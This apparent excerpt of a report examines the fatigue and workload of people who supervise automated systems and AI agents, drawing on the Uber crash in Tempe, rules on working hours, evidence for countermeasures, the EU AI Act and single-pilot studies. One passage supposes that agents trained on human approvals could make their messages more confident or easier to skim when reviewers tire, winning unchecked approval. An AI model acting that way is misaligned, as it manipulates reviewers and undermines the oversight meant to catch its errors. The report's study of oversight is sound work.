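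Some evidence suggests that breaks help with this kind of work. Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist's week using a study of trainee radiologists, whose performance fell during each day, partly recovered after midday breaks and recovered less late in the week. When the combined system took account of the time of day, its average score for distinguishing X-rays with a given finding from those without it rose from 0.79 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they had exaggerated the changes in performance to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of the gain does not predict what a hospital would see.

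Between sessions, FALCON makes the opposite simplification and resets the person completely, as if everyone had slept well. After a week of short nights, the starting accuracy and perhaps the whole curve should be lower. One could set the starting point with the two-process model of sleep and use the count to describe what happens during the shift. This would still leave out the loss of skill in someone who hasn't handled a case for hours, because in FALCON a person who has warmed up never has to warm up again.

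### The data such a model needs

Each assumption needs its own kind of data, and several of them are hard to tell apart in ordinary work records. For example, people who have handled the most cases have usually also worked the longest.

| What the model has to estimate | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| How accuracy changes over a session | Answers from the same people throughout whole sessions, with the correct answer for each case |
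| Whether cases or hours tire people | Sessions of equal length with different numbers of cases |
| The cost of watching the AI | Equal numbers of cases for the person, with more or fewer AI cases to watch |
| Recovery | Breaks of different lengths, at times chosen at random |
| Sleep and time of day | Hours of sleep, time awake and the start of each shift |
| Differences between people | Many sessions from each person |
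| The effect of difficult cases | Some cases assigned at random, early and late in the session |

Random assignment matters most after the system is in use. Alves and colleagues warn that a very skilled analyst may receive the hardest cases and then appear to be getting worse. They suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, to compare people fairly and provide data for retraining. Someone also has to establish the correct answers, including for cases the AI kept. The resulting record of each person's mistakes could be misused to monitor them, so Mou and colleagues recommend using it only to decide who takes a case.

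Estimating one person's accuracy curve takes a lot of data. Suppose an operator's accuracy falls from 90% at the start of a session to 85% at the end. For that difference to be twice its standard error, researchers need about 350 answers from each end, which could take dozens of sessions. To measure how often she misses survivors, they can use only images that contain a survivor. If one image in a hundred does, they would need about 35,000 images from the start of her sessions and as many from the end, so they would have to plant test images or combine data from many operators.

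## Which rules and work designs keep fatigue and workload within limits?

Most employers have to design supervisory jobs without data of this kind. Uber did so in 2017 for the operators in its self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the trip in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. An attentive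 driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The investigators found no evidence that she was tired. She had seven hours available for sleep the night before and had been driving for about 45 minutes, under a company limit of ten hours.

Until the autumn of 2017, however, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had nobody beside her to object if she used a phone. According to Fortune (2019), other developers, such as Cruise, used two people.

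Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because its radar could interfere with the test equipment. In an emergency, Uber's software waited one second before braking hard, to give the operator time to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software didn't brake at full force. The design therefore relied on the operator when the software was most likely to fail.

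One way to separate individual error from poor work design is to ask whether another person in the same job would probably have done better. Many operators would have obeyed Uber's ban on phones, so the error was partly hers. But she had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and long, uneventful monitoring makes people's attention drift. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the others, but it didn't change the job. The NTSB concluded that Uber had failed to guard against automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, typically because it rarely fails.

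After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and restored the Volvo's emergency braking. It installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. The time limit would not have prevented this crash, which happened 45 minutes into the drive, but it may help with other risks.

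### Limits on hours and fatigue risk management

Fixed limits set how long people may work and how long they must rest. Under US rules, an airline pilot in a two-pilot crew must have at least ten hours off before flight duty. The maximum duty is 9 to 14 hours, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. A duty that starts at 13:00 can last at most 12 hours, so under these rules the operator in the van would have stopped by 01:00, three hours before anyone asked her to judge a doubtful shape. Fixed limits are easy to check, and they don't require tired people to judge their own condition. But they are the same for someone who slept badly before a shift as for someone who slept well.

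Under fatigue risk management, the employer works out which duties are likely to be dangerous, changes them, and checks whether the changes helped. It can use sleep records, alertness tests, staff reports and models such as SAFTE. The US rules let an airline exceed the fixed limits if the regulator accepts that its fatigue system is at least as safe. Singapore Airlines used this kind of approach when it began non-stop flights to the United States in 2004, some of which lasted about 18 hours. The four pilots on each flight took turns sleeping on board, and researchers measured crews' sleep and alertness on the new routes. The method can fit an unusual job better than a fixed limit, but it depends on honest data, and an employer may prefer data that justify longer shifts.

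Uber had limits on hours but no fatigue programme. A month before the crash, it sent supervisors a memo reminding them that operators who felt tired could go home without punishment. The NTSB found no other communication with operators about fatigue.

Limits on hours work best when harm builds up with time awake or time on duty. They don't prevent passive fatigue, because attention can fail within half an hour of quiet monitoring. They also don't control review load. For example, if two people each supervise coding agents for eight hours, one might get 40 requests for approval, or one every 12 minutes, and have time to read them. The other might get 400, or one every 72 seconds, and not have time.

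Rules can limit how long people monitor without a break. People who check X-ray images of cabin baggage at EU airports should not normally spend more than 20 minutes at a stretch reviewing a continuous flow of images, and must then do something else for at least ten minutes. There is no equivalent general rule for people who approve the actions of AI agents.

### How good is the evidence for each countermeasure?

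The evidence for **breaks** is fairly good. In 2003, Philip Tucker and colleagues reported on injuries at a car assembly plant where people worked for about two hours between breaks. The risk of injury was about twice as high in the last half hour before a break as in the first half hour after one. This was manual work rather than monitoring, but the pattern agrees with laboratory research on vigilance. Before the crash, Uber let operators drive for up to 4.5 hours without a required break, which is far too long for quiet monitoring. Nobody has established the best interval for supervisors of AI agents. The evidence for rotation is weaker because the benefit depends on the next task. Moving from one quiet screen to another may not restore much attention.

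The evidence for **fewer, better chosen requests** is mixed. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that primary-care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each extra reminder they received during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders also reduced acceptance. But the researchers didn't establish which reminders the clinicians should have accepted, so some rejections may have been sensible. In Yan's experiment with an AI assistant, people who received fewer requests did not scrutinise them more closely. The model of a reviewer with limited capacity shows how sending fewer cases could catch more errors, but not how many cases a real person can handle.

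**Planted test items** have good support in visual search. Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into a picture of a real bag, then show the screener whether they found it. This measures performance and also makes targets less rare. In a laboratory search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed about 30% of targets when targets appeared in 1% of images, and 7% when they appeared in half. In a later study, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again.

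The same method could work for requests from an AI agent. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, adding 20 harmless fakes to every 1,000 requests would make about one in 49 look dangerous. Reviewers would have more reason to read carefully and would find out when they had missed something. But planted items test only the dangers that someone thought to imitate, and reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes. Anthropic's test of approvals included one planted dangerous command per person, so it measured how carefully people checked requests, but not whether regular planting makes them more careful.

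Moderate laboratory evidence supports **periods of manual work**. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored an automated system and then did its task by hand for ten minutes. They were better at noticing failures after the automation resumed. Bainbridge had recommended regular manual control for a different reason, to preserve skill. An experiment this short can't show how much manual work keeps someone skilled over several years.

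A **second reviewer** may add less safety than expected, because both reviewers can miss the same requests. Suppose each misses 30% of dangerous requests. If their mistakes are independent, 9% get past both. But if a fifth of the dangerous requests look so harmless that everybody misses them, and each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the rest, each still misses 30%, but about 21% get past both.

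In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions, so adding a second person may not halve the risk. The NTSB considered Uber's removal of the second operator serious partly because that person could also remind the first to watch the road. This is plausible, but we can't tell from one crash how often a colleague would have prevented it. A second reviewer is most useful if they decide before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

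The best evidence for **staffing ratios** comes from nursing. In 2016, Queensland in Australia required 27 public hospitals to limit the number of patients per nurse. Matthew McHugh and colleagues later found that patients' odds of dying within 30 days fell by about 11% in those hospitals, with no similar fall in the comparison hospitals. This supports the principle of having enough staff, but it is little help in deciding how many robots or agents to assign to each person. The evidence on that still comes mostly from short simulations.

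### Proposals for people who supervise AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires, and that people get used to accepting fluent answers. The paper connects existing research on these effects but reports no new experiment, and it doesn't show how quickly a particular supervisor's abilities decline.

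Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job. The software could ask reviewers to record their own decision before showing the agent's, or to name an assumption that their approval depends on. It could also group related changes so that people review a complete piece of work instead of approving each step. The employer would provide breaks, rotate staff, have them keep practising the work without AI, and avoid rewarding them for the number of approvals. It would also ensure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it.

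Some of these proposals have indirect support. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Designs that made people think before accepting the AI's advice reduced their reliance on wrong answers, compared with designs that only explained the advice. People liked the first kind less, though, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction may remove them.

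Two of the monitoring proposals are new and untested. One tracks whether reviewers stop asking for more information as the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim when reviewers show signs of fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop could cause this change in messages if developers train agents on people's approvals. Tired reviewers may approve a smooth summary without checking it, and training would then favour smoother summaries. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that measures can stop working once they become targets. For example, a reviewer who knows that the employer counts requests for information can request more without reading it.

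Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem at the level of an organisation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework they wrote for the Australian government at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. Oversight saturation, as they call it, occurs when agents produce more activity than people can review. Reviewers begin to trust the output too readily, approve by reflex, disengage and eventually lose the skills they need. An organisation may not notice this because none of it has to cause a visible failure at first.

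Their main remedy is to set a maximum sustainable review load for each person, risk level and period. The organisation would track measures such as how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often reviewers overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. If the load got too high, it would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers.

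If 12 agents each send a high-risk request every 20 minutes, they send 36 an hour. If a reviewer can handle 15 an hour properly, the organisation could let each agent send a request only every 48 minutes, keep five agents running, or employ three reviewers. This calculation requires knowing the reviewer's limit. Reid and colleagues don't supply one and haven't tested whether their thresholds prevent errors. They do suggest comparing reviewers' normal performance with their performance on the same cases when they have enough time, which is a sensible way to find the limit.

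### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI, such as systems used in recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 14*, providers must design these systems to allow human oversight. Under the wording on the website of the law firm activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override its output and stop the system.

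Article 14 sets no limits on workload, such as how long a person may monitor, how many decisions they may review in an hour or how many systems they may supervise. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name, it normally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It doesn't specify how much time they get to do this.

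The requirement for *effective* oversight can reasonably be read as implying a limit, since somebody who has three seconds for each decision cannot oversee it effectively, but it gives an employer no figure to plan with. The duty to make overseers aware of their own bias is also a modest safeguard. In Skitka's experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the automation had missed.

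The rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to Leaseurope, a European trade association for leasing companies.

### One pilot in the cockpit

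Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other slept, according to a study of the idea by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The manufacturers argued that existing automation, with new procedures and training, could make this possible. This arrangement might later lead to airliners with only one pilot on board.

In September 2024, researchers tested reduced crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. According to EASA, they measured workload, situation awareness and decision-making in normal flight and after failures. EASA says the overall study concluded that safety equal to that of a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. The study reached the same conclusion about airliners with only one pilot on board, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*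 (2025).

AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking among the main concerns. A colleague who has just woken is a poor backup in an emergency that leaves little time to respond.

The regulator asked whether reduced crews would be as safe as the present arrangement, and the evidence wasn't good enough to say yes. That doesn't prove reduced crews are dangerous, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a person. Uber removed its second operator without first showing that the change was safe, so it discovered the risk only once the cars were on public roads.

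### Should people approve routine actions?

Anthropic justifies its automated check by arguing that people add little when they approve an agent's routine actions. Reid and colleagues also favour automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions, with people reviewing those that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain. Automating routine approvals can free up a lot of attention. Approving 1,000 routine actions at ten seconds each takes about 2.8 hours, which is enough time to spend 200 seconds on each of 50 serious decisions.

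The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes removing human checks. It objects to having fewer safety professionals on the flight deck and warns that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. The association also has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but EASA's doubts about cross-checking independently support its position.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents can do some things without approval, but reject the broader claim that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such reliable AI, and that even a very good agent will sometimes fail when people have conflicting needs. Training on human approval can't guarantee reliability either, because people often prefer confident, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people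 to keep overseers in practice.

Much of the disagreement is about whether software can identify in advance which actions are routine. If it labels a dangerous action as routine, nobody will review it. For actions that are easy to undo, an automated check with a known error rate is probably better than a person pressing the same key all day. The case for a rested reviewer with enough time is much stronger when actions are irreversible.

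An organisation can check the labels by having people carefully review a random sample of the actions it approved automatically. If they find no errors in 300 actions, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. With 1,000 automatic approvals a day, that could still mean almost ten errors a day, which may be tolerable for misplaced files but not for payments or deleted records.
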